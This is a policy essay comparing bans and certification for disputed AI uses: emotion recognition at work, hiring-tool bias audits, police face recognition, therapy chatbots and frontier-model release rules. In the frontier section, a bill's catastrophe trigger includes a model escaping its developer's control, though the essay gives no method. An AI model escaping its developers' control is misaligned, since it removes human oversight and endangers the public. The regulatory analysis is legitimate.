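The United States has no federal law written specifically for employers' use of emotion recognition, but Hinkle, then a law student, argued that employers already violate the 1988 Act when they use video interviews that analyze an applicant's emotional signals, because these interviews are a modern lie detector. Her argument depends on how well the interviews fit each part of the Act's definition of a lie detector.

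The definition requires a mechanical or electrical device. Interview software runs on electrical equipment, and the applicant's camera and microphone collect the signals. The *Veazey* ruling on the tape recorder weakens the objection an employer could raise that software alone is not a device, because a video interview works in much the same way, with one program recording the applicant and another analyzing the file.

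The device must also be a polygraph, one of the other named machines, or something "similar". Whether software meets this requirement depends on what it analyzes. The Act names voice stress analyzers, so software that judges applicants by their tone of voice is a close match. Facial analysis is a slightly weaker match, but it also infers a state of mind from involuntary physical signs. Software that scores only a transcript is much harder to fit into the definition, because a transcript of spoken answers closely resembles the oral honesty tests that the Labor Department allows.

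HireVue's 2021 decision to drop facial analysis therefore removed only some of its legal risk. Hinkle reports that the company continued to analyze word choice, intonation and behavior. Intonation is the riskiest of these under the Act.

The hardest requirement to satisfy is the purpose, which is that someone must use the device or its results to give a diagnostic opinion about a person's honesty. Hinkle describes the products as linking physical responses to desirable traits, "namely honesty", but a vendor may say that its product measures enthusiasm, teamwork or fit for the job. If that is true, the Act does not apply, however poor the science. The case for applying the Act is much stronger if the software produces a score for integrity or trustworthiness. The Act refers to the honesty of an individual, not the truth of a statement, so a general rating of character could qualify even if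 the software never labels an answer a lie.

Private employers could not use a product that meets the definition, because the exemptions available to them cover only polygraph tests.

Hinkle's argument is therefore strong for a product that rates honesty from voice or facial signals and weak for one that scores the content of answers for general job skills. Many products probably fall between the two. No federal court appears to have decided the question.

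The closest case arose under Massachusetts law, which bans lie detector tests in employment and requires employers to print a notice of the ban on job applications. Brendan Baker applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS in 2021 and took a HireVue video interview. According to his lawsuit, the questions included "What does integrity mean to you?", and software analyzed applicants' faces and voices to help score them. Baker said CVS had not given the required notice.

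His case had an advantage over one under federal law, because the Massachusetts definition includes written examinations as well as devices. CVS could not avoid the law simply by comparing the interview to a written honesty test. In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, but the ruling was about whether an applicant could sue over the missing notice. CVS later settled, so no court decided whether the interview was a lie detector.

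The case still shows why employers might take the argument seriously. An applicant can more easily prove that an application form lacked a required sentence than that the software misjudged them.

### California's ban

California's AB 1883 deals with emotion directly. The Assembly gave the bill final approval in August 2026 by 56 votes to 8, and the governor signed it on September 30 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Most California laws take effect on the January 1 after they are signed.

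The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict emotional states, or to collect neural data, which means measurements of activity in the brain or nerves. An AI system that measures sweating through skin sensors might also fall under the rule on neural data, because nerves control the sweat glands.

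An analysis by the California Legislature describes an earlier version of the bill that would also have restricted facial recognition and let employees sue. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) describes an earlier version that would have stopped employers from drawing conclusions from the way an employee walks. The final law dropped these provisions and leaves enforcement mainly to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

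The narrowing fits Governor Gavin Newsom's objection to a broader bill on automated employment decisions, which he vetoed in 2025. In the veto message, quoted in HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of ‘emotional AI’ at work*, he objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools. A ban on one disputed use is easier to defend against this objection than a set of duties for every automated tool.

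AB 1883 is broader than the EU's ban in some ways. It is not limited to tools that use biometric data, so it can cover software that judges an employee's mood from emails or chat messages. It also covers state and local government employers, which the 1988 Act exempts. A separate exemption for defense, space and aircraft work applies only where a federal law or binding contract makes the tool reasonably necessary, so it is narrower than an exemption for a whole industry.

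The law is weaker in three other respects. First, its definition of an employee covers only current staff, and it never mentions applicants, so a company can apparently still use emotion recognition in job interviews. Video interviews are among the most prominent uses of emotion recognition today. The same gap in the 1988 Act would have left most polygraph screening legal.

The safety exception is also loosely worded. The ban exempts an employer's use of a surveillance tool "to ensure safety" but does not define the term. A warehouse operator could claim that it looks for angry workers to prevent violence. The EU guidelines at least exclude the protection of property, while California leaves the limits to its officials and courts.

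The maximum penalty is $500 for each violation, compared with $26,262 under the 1988 Act. A call center that monitors 2,000 agents could owe $1 million if officials count each agent as a separate violation, but only $500 if they count the whole system as one. Prosecutors and the commissioner can also ask a court to order the employer to stop and to award punitive damages and legal costs, which may worry a large employer more than the fine.

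Burger King's headset assistant, Patty, would be a difficult case. The company told the Associated Press that it meant to use Patty for coaching and not to track individual employees. Counting how often someone uses friendly phrases does not necessarily require inferring how they feel. But if the software turned those counts into a rating of an employee's mood, the law would probably apply.

### The federal bill

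The federal *Stop Spying Bosses Act* also contains a rule on emotion. Senators Edward Markey, Brian Schatz and Cory Booker introduced it on June 18, 2026, with support from the AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Senator Markey's office (*Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act*, 2026). The House version went to committee five days later, and LegiScan's *US HB9402* (2026) shows no further progress as of August. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

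The U.S. House bill *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026) would forbid employers to use employee data to predict any emotion "unrelated to the work" of the employee. The rule would mainly stop employers from predicting feelings about private matters, which is far short of a ban on emotion recognition. A call center could argue that an agent's irritation is related to the work, and a store could say the same about a cashier's cheerfulness. However, the bill also protects job applicants, and it applies to public agencies as well as private employers with at least 11 workers.

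| | EU ban | California AB 1883 | Federal bill | 1988 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it targets | Inferring emotions from biometric data | Inferring emotional state with AI, or collecting neural data | Predicting emotions unrelated to the work | Devices used to judge honesty |
| Job applicants | Covered, under the guidelines | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered |
| Government employers | Covered, outside defense and national security | State and local bodies covered | Covered | Exempt |
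| Mood inferred from written messages | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if unrelated to the work | Not covered |
| Main exceptions | Medical and safety reasons | Safety, and some federal defense, space and aircraft work | Predictions related to the work | Specific incidents, security and drug companies |

### Objections to banning detection

Some critics object to banning the detection itself. In a Forbes column, reposted by MEXC as *Lawmakers Aiming To Prohibit AI From Detecting Human Emotions Or Mental States* (2026), Lance Eliot argued that a ban would damage a language model's ability to use language at all. Language models work with statistical relationships between words, he wrote, so a model that reads "I feel frustrated" will connect it with other words about distress. A ban could also stop a chatbot from noticing that a user was in trouble. Eliot would instead require companies to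 tell users about the detection, ask for their consent, and limit how they exploit the result.

This is a good objection to a general ban on AI that detects emotion, but it is much weaker against AB 1883, which applies to employers that use a surveillance tool on their staff to infer emotions. An employer that provides a chatbot to help with paperwork does not obviously break the law when the chatbot replies sympathetically to a tired employee. Consent also protects employees less than consumers, as was the case with "voluntary" polygraph tests.

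Eliot's point about how language models work does raise an enforcement problem. An employer could not give a polygraph test without the person knowing. Now a manager can give a recorded call to a general-purpose model, without buying an emotion recognition product, and ask whether the employee sounds resentful. The employee may never know. A ban on inferring emotion is therefore harder to enforce than the 1988 Act unless employers must also disclose what they analyze, as the federal bill would require.

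## How certification of disputed AI uses has worked

Governments have left many disputed AI uses legal on condition that someone checks them first. New York City did this with hiring software, and the EU plans to do it with a long list of "high-risk" systems. For police face recognition and AI therapy, some US states chose certification and other places chose a ban, so the two approaches can be compared more directly.

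| Certificate | What the check covers | Who does it | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring software | Selection rates by sex and race | An auditor the employer hires | Nothing; the law sets no minimum |
| EU, high-risk systems | Documents, risks, data, accuracy, human oversight | Usually the maker | The law's general requirements |
| Virginia, police face recognition | The matching software | A federal laboratory | 98 percent true positives |
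| Utah, therapy chatbots | The supplier's written safety policy | The supplier, which files it with the state | A policy with the required contents |
| US Food and Drug Administration, medical software | Safety and effectiveness for a stated medical use | The agency | Evidence the agency accepts |

### New York City's bias audits

The New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* in November of that year, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

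The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

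Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 has complied once it publishes the number, although it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top ten, and nine of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

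An impact ratio does not measure validity, and neither did the bias audit that HireVue cited. In the next table, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that half of each group could do well.

| Tool | Men chosen | Women chosen | Impact ratio for women | Chosen people who can do the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks names from a hat | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | About 50% |
| Picks only people who can't do the job | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 0% |
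| Picks only people who can, but misses ten women | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 100% |

The worst tool gets a perfect ratio, while the most accurate one gets the lowest ratio because it treats women unfairly. Federal civil rights law comes closer to addressing validity. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under this law for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law.

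### What employers published

In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the search and a follow-up survey found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 253 did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one of them needs an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. An outsider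 usually can't check such an answer, so nobody can calculate how many employers are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

The published audits probably also overrepresent tools with good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, break that rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. This can be a sensible choice, because one continuing violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad published ratio could be used as evidence in a discrimination suit that might cost the client much more.

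Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. This is roughly compatible with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386. Those ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3 percent of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, especially when the group is small.

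Missing data makes the ratios even harder to interpret. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose the tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women also had 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the ratio for women would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, 28 percent of the ratios were below 0.8.

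Some audits had even less connection to real hiring. The city lets auditors use test data when there is too little real data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so an audit may include few or none of an employer's own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) traces part of the problem to the city's rules, which leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

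### Enforcement in New York City

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's complaint line to report problems with hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the city told one caller to complain to the employer.

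The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Because these companies had at least tried to comply, the comparison is better evidence of the quality of the city's checks than of how many employers break the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because most test complaints were misdirected. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement,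 but its account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

The department may do better from now on because it has more money and staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them.

No comparable city banned hiring software, so we can't tell whether a ban would have worked better. The audit requirement has done little as a certificate because it sets no pass mark. A good tool and a bad one are equally likely to pass, so *t* / *f* in the earlier model is 1. The requirement may still have had some effect through publicity. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

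A ban with the same definition would have shared the law's biggest weakness, because employers could still have said that their software only assisted a human. The 1988 polygraph ban avoided this problem by forbidding employers even to ask for a test. A ban also makes sense only if hiring software does more harm than good overall. The study of 1,363 stores found no fall in minority hiring after they adopted a computerized test, which is a reason to doubt that every such tool does more harm than good.

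### How the EU certifies high-risk AI

The high-risk systems in Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which include hiring software as well as AI polygraphs, need a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets the law before selling it. It usually has four steps:

1. The maker sets up a system for quality control and documents the product's design, data, testing and risks.
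2. It checks the product against the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, cybersecurity, record-keeping and human oversight.
3. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that European products carry, and registers the system in an EU database.
4. It monitors the system after sale and repeats the assessment if it changes the system substantially.

For most Annex III uses, the maker does all of this itself. Biometric systems, including emotion recognition, are the exception. Article 43 of the Act requires their makers to use an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they have fully applied official technical standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses for which outside assessors need to be designated.

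Because the Act does not list AI polygraphs under biometrics, this division would let a company certify the lie detector it sells, unless the product also counts as emotion recognition. New York requires a more independent check for a hiring tool, although the European check covers much more, including accuracy, which the New York audit leaves out. However, the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no number.

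Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. A maker that follows an official standard can presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirement. In July 2026 the EU postponed certification because the European standards bodies were late with the standards and many national governments were late in setting up authorities to supervise the system. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards before the requirements took effect.

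| Rule | Original start | Start after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, including emotion recognition at work | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Certification of Annex III uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Certification of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material | – | December 2, 2026 |

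Even under the new dates, a maker that has sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same design without certification until it changes that design significantly. A company could release a hiring program in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. The exemption does not apply to banned uses.

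The bans therefore took effect almost three years before certification will. They needed no technical standard, because an employer does not have to measure a system's accuracy to know that it infers workers' emotions. The amendment that delayed certification also added a ban, which took effect about four months after publication. But this ban works partly like certification, because it covers a general image generator only if the banned images are a foreseeable result and the maker lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Someone will have to judge which safeguards are adequate, and that may take as long as writing a standard.

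The workplace emotion ban took effect before certification began, but there are no outcomes to compare yet, because there are no known fines under the ban and nothing has been certified. The delay in certification does show that a use promised certification can be left with little new regulation while it waits. If the invented numbers from the earlier model are read as yearly values, 16 months without a rule would lose 0.80 per system. The strong certifier, which gains 0.10 a year, would then need eight years to catch up with a ban.

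That calculation assumes that the use is harmful on average, which may be wrong for much of Annex III. For uses that are harmful on average, the EU could have imposed a moratorium until the standards were ready. This would also have given makers a reason to help finish the standards. They have very little reason to help during a delay that leaves their products on sale.

### Police face recognition in San Francisco and Virginia

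Police use face recognition mostly to identify someone in a photograph. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for faces in a database, such as a mugshot collection, and returns the closest candidates. An investigator then decides whether any of them is the person in the photograph.

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other city departments from using facial recognition. In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using it without specific permission from the legislature. A year later the legislature gave that permission, with conditions. The software must reach at least 98 percent true positives in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, and show little difference in performance between racial groups and between men and women. Police may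 not use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant or arrest, and may not track people in real time.

The Virginia rule has strengths as a certificate because an independent laboratory tests the software on its own pictures and the law sets a numerical standard. But a true positive rate covers only searches in which the right person is in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, the culprit is in the database in 600 of them, and the software always returns its best candidate. With a true positive rate of 98 percent, it finds 588 culprits. In the other 412 searches it returns someone innocent, so 41 percent of the leads are wrong. Requiring a minimum score for each match would remove many of these wrong leads, but it would also miss some culprits. Blurred camera images can also produce more errors than the pictures used in a test.

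The rule that a match is not probable cause is therefore at least as important as the 98 percent figure. It makes the police treat a match as a reason to investigate further, as the National Research Council advised for failed polygraph tests.

The best-known wrongful arrests happened when officers did not do that. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches after software matched his old driver's license photo to a store video. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a photo lineup held directly after one. A lineup can repeat the software's mistake because the software has picked someone who looks like the culprit, and a witness may easily pick the same person.

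By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans whom police wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. None of these arrests was in San Francisco or Virginia, but this is almost no evidence of either rule's effect. San Francisco has about 0.25 percent of the US population and Virginia about 2.6 percent, so if the eight arrests were distributed by population, we would expect about 0.02 in San Francisco and 0.2 in Virginia. The true total is also unknown, since police often do not tell defendants that software led police to them.

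Evasion is better documented. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five face recognition searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the city's rules, but the department faced no penalty. In Austin, Texas, which had also restricted the technology, officers got results from at least 13 searches through a neighboring force. Retail chains had used the same method when they sent Maryland job applicants to Virginia for polygraph tests.

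Five known searches in about five years is few for a large police department, so the ban probably prevented most use. But these are only the searches the department disclosed. Unlike a polygraph test, a face search is invisible to the person it targets, so violations are harder to detect. An officer in Virginia has less reason to evade the rules, because a lawful search is available.

The harm from banning police use of face recognition is the crimes that police then fail to solve or prevent. A 2024 study by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that homicide and other serious violence fell after police adopted face recognition. Cities that buy the software may improve their policing in other ways at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the software contributed. An earlier study by some of the same researchers linked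 face recognition to wider racial gaps in arrests, but the 2024 study found no such effect for violent crime.

On present evidence, Virginia's approach looks somewhat better for identifying suspects in serious crimes. Someone can measure whether the software works, the tester does not depend on the companies it tests, and the limits on how police use a match address the worst errors. This judgment rests on the rule's design, because these sources do not compare wrongful arrests or solved crimes before and after Virginia's change. It also does not answer people who object to the surveillance itself and would want a ban even if the software never made a mistake. Virginia partly agrees with them about live tracking of people in public.

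### AI therapy

Therapy chatbots hold conversations meant to relieve depression, anxiety or other mental health problems. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy. The law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions. They may use AI for support work such as scheduling and notes, though recording sessions requires the client's written consent. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

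Utah had set conditions on mental health chatbots a few months earlier. Its law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human, restricts advertising in the conversation and forbids the supplier from selling users' personal health information. A supplier also gains a legal defense against some claims if it writes a safety policy, files it with the state and follows it. The policy must cover matters such as testing and the involvement of licensed therapists, but the state does not test whether the chatbot helps anyone.

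The US Food and Drug Administration does ask that question. A company that markets software to treat a mental illness is selling a medical device, and it generally needs the agency's authorization. In March 2024 the agency cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression that uses fixed exercises and lessons. It had not authorized any therapy products based on generative AI, the technology behind current chatbots, when its advisers met to discuss them in November 2025.

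Researchers can test therapy chatbots like other treatments, by randomly assigning people to use one or go without and comparing their symptoms on standard scales. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, a Dartmouth College team gave 106 adults a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent, considerably more than in the waiting-list group.

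This is good evidence that a carefully designed chatbot can help. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, which may not happen with a commercial app. People on a waiting list also know they aren't being treated, so part of the benefit may have come from expectation or attention. The Rejoyn trial shows how much that can matter, because its comparison group used a sham app and also improved, and Rejoyn's advantage was only about two points on a 60-point scale.

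The Illinois ban covers Therabot and an untested chatbot alike. Certification should do better than a ban if good products are possible and a trial can identify them, and AI therapy meets this condition far better than emotion recognition does. The case for the ban is that few products had passed such a trial when Illinois acted, and that the harm from a bad answer to a suicidal user may be irreversible. Utah's rules fall between a ban and certification. They deal well with privacy and deception, but a supplier could write an excellent policy for a chatbot that doesn't work.

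The device route checks the right thing, but it is slow and expensive. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the agency's requirements. Companies can also avoid the route by describing their product as "wellness" instead of treatment. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that one app, Earkick, had stopped calling its chatbot a therapist and now described it as being for "self care".

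Those users may not have gone to a human therapist, who costs far more and may have a long waiting list. Some will have turned to a general-purpose chatbot, which they can ask for the same kind of help even though it isn't sold as therapy. The ban has done harm if the chatbot handles a crisis worse than the app they lost, but it has changed little except the label if the app was no better. The trials tested products rather than laws, so they can't show which happened. Finding out would require comparing what people in Illinois, Utah and a state with neither rule used after 2025, and how many of them got better, went without help or came to harm.

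## Rules that stop or condition the release of frontier AI models

A hiring program does one job, so a certifier can check whether it does that job well. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at the time, can draft a contract, write software or help plan a cyberattack. Lawmakers have therefore mostly tried to regulate the whole model, usually at release.

As of December 2026, no American law requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The main proposal in Congress, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October 2026. It would require the government to persuade a court before suspending a model.

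| Rule and status | What triggers it | Who must show what | Who decides | How a restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules (binding) | Offering generative AI to the public | Developer must pass security and content checks | Internet regulator | Regulator accepts the filing |
| EU AI Act (binding) | Training with over 10²⁵ operations | Developer must assess and reduce risks; Commission must justify a restriction | European Commission | No fixed date |
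| California and New York laws (binding; New York's from January 2027) | Training with over 10²⁶ operations | Developer must publish its safety plans and report incidents | Developer | No power to stop a release |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signing it | Company must hire an auditor | Company | No power to stop a release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department must justify its order | Secretary of Commerce, with later court review | Lapses after 45 or 90 days unless renewed |
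| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department must prove its case | Federal court | As the court orders |
| Statement on Superintelligence (petition) | Developing superintelligence | Supporters of development must show it is safe and wanted | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public support |

### Laws already passed

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Under the accompanying technical standard, testers check at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable.

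Most of the risks in that standard concern political or otherwise unlawful content. A pass mark that allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 may be reasonable for offensive remarks, but it would be useless for instructions on making a biological weapon, because one answer could be enough. The filing rule also doesn't cover companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

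The EU lets developers release a model without permission but can act afterward. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The burden of proof is therefore split between the developer, which has to show that it did the required work, and the Commission, which needs serious grounds for concern before it can restrict the model.

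California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal before signing. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that Illinois lawmakers went further than either state by requiring independent audits in their SB 315.

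### Promises and outside assessors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses similar issues but is not legally binding. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that President Trump published it on September 29, 2026, and that "super intelligence" in its title means AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has promised to set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, when a board committee should also meet to review compliance. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of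 the terms as "police yourselves".

The accord could produce useful information if the auditors publish what they find. But an auditor can refuse a certificate only when a company fails a standard, and under the accord each company writes its own. New York City's bias audits had the same weakness. A June 2026 executive order sets up federal agency reviews of new frontier models, but these are also voluntary, writes Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call.

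Two developers have given outsiders much closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

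Assessors inside a company can see problems long before release, which is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement. However, they have no power to stop anything, and they need the company's agreement to stay. This gives them some reason to avoid a dispute over a borderline finding, even if the company never interferes.

### How the two American bills would stop a model

Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophe more similarly than the argument over them suggests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic's draft applies to a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers and a somewhat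 longer list of causes.

Both bills also leave the burden of proof with the government. They differ over who has to be convinced, and over whether the model stays in use in the meantime. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency would run as follows:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent.
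2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing within the department. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary has to make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

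If both sides use all their time, the Secretary decides on day 40 and has five days left to issue the final order. The Secretary must lift an order early once the developer meets its conditions or the danger has passed. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can lead to prison.

Courts can review the order before it becomes final only on constitutional grounds. Once it is final, a judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a reasonable order would stand even if the judge disagreed with it.

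Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the model's evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft never mentions the harm that leaving the model available could do.

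A serious argument for going to court first is that a Secretary who disliked a company could use an emergency power against it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary may also have picked the officer who hears the company's objection. Hashim, a critic of the draft, thinks Anthropic wrote it to protect itself after the executive branch targeted the company.

But a wrongful release could do more harm than a wrongful order. The order could cost a developer 45 days of sales before a court reviewed it, while the release could kill many people, and nobody can recall a model once its files are public. This supports stopping the model first and arguing afterward, provided that the order expires on its own. Congress could address much of Anthropic's concern by keeping the immediate order and requiring a judge to review it within days.

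Anthropic has not defended every part of its draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put its existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and finds it inadequate, because a company that circulates a bill shows what it would accept.

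### Certifying the certifiers

Both bills also provide for outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act requires developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This organization judges whether a developer's safeguards are strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

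Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. It would fail the assessment because its expected loss, $100 billion, exceeds its benefits. But the assessment mainly leads to recommended corrections and reports to the government, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). To stop the model, the Secretary would have to find that the catastrophe was "present or impending". A model whose danger might take years to appear could therefore fail the assessment and never meet the test for an emergency order.

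The two bills treat evaluators very differently. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the easiest audit at the lowest price. The draft forbids payments that depend on the result, but evaluators would still want to be hired again, which was also the problem with the website seals that TRUSTe sold.

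Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator has to demonstrate independence from the AI industry to get a license. It loses the license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to act. The bill protects licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so it relies mainly on licensing to keep them strict. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for doing so little to set up the office that would implement it.

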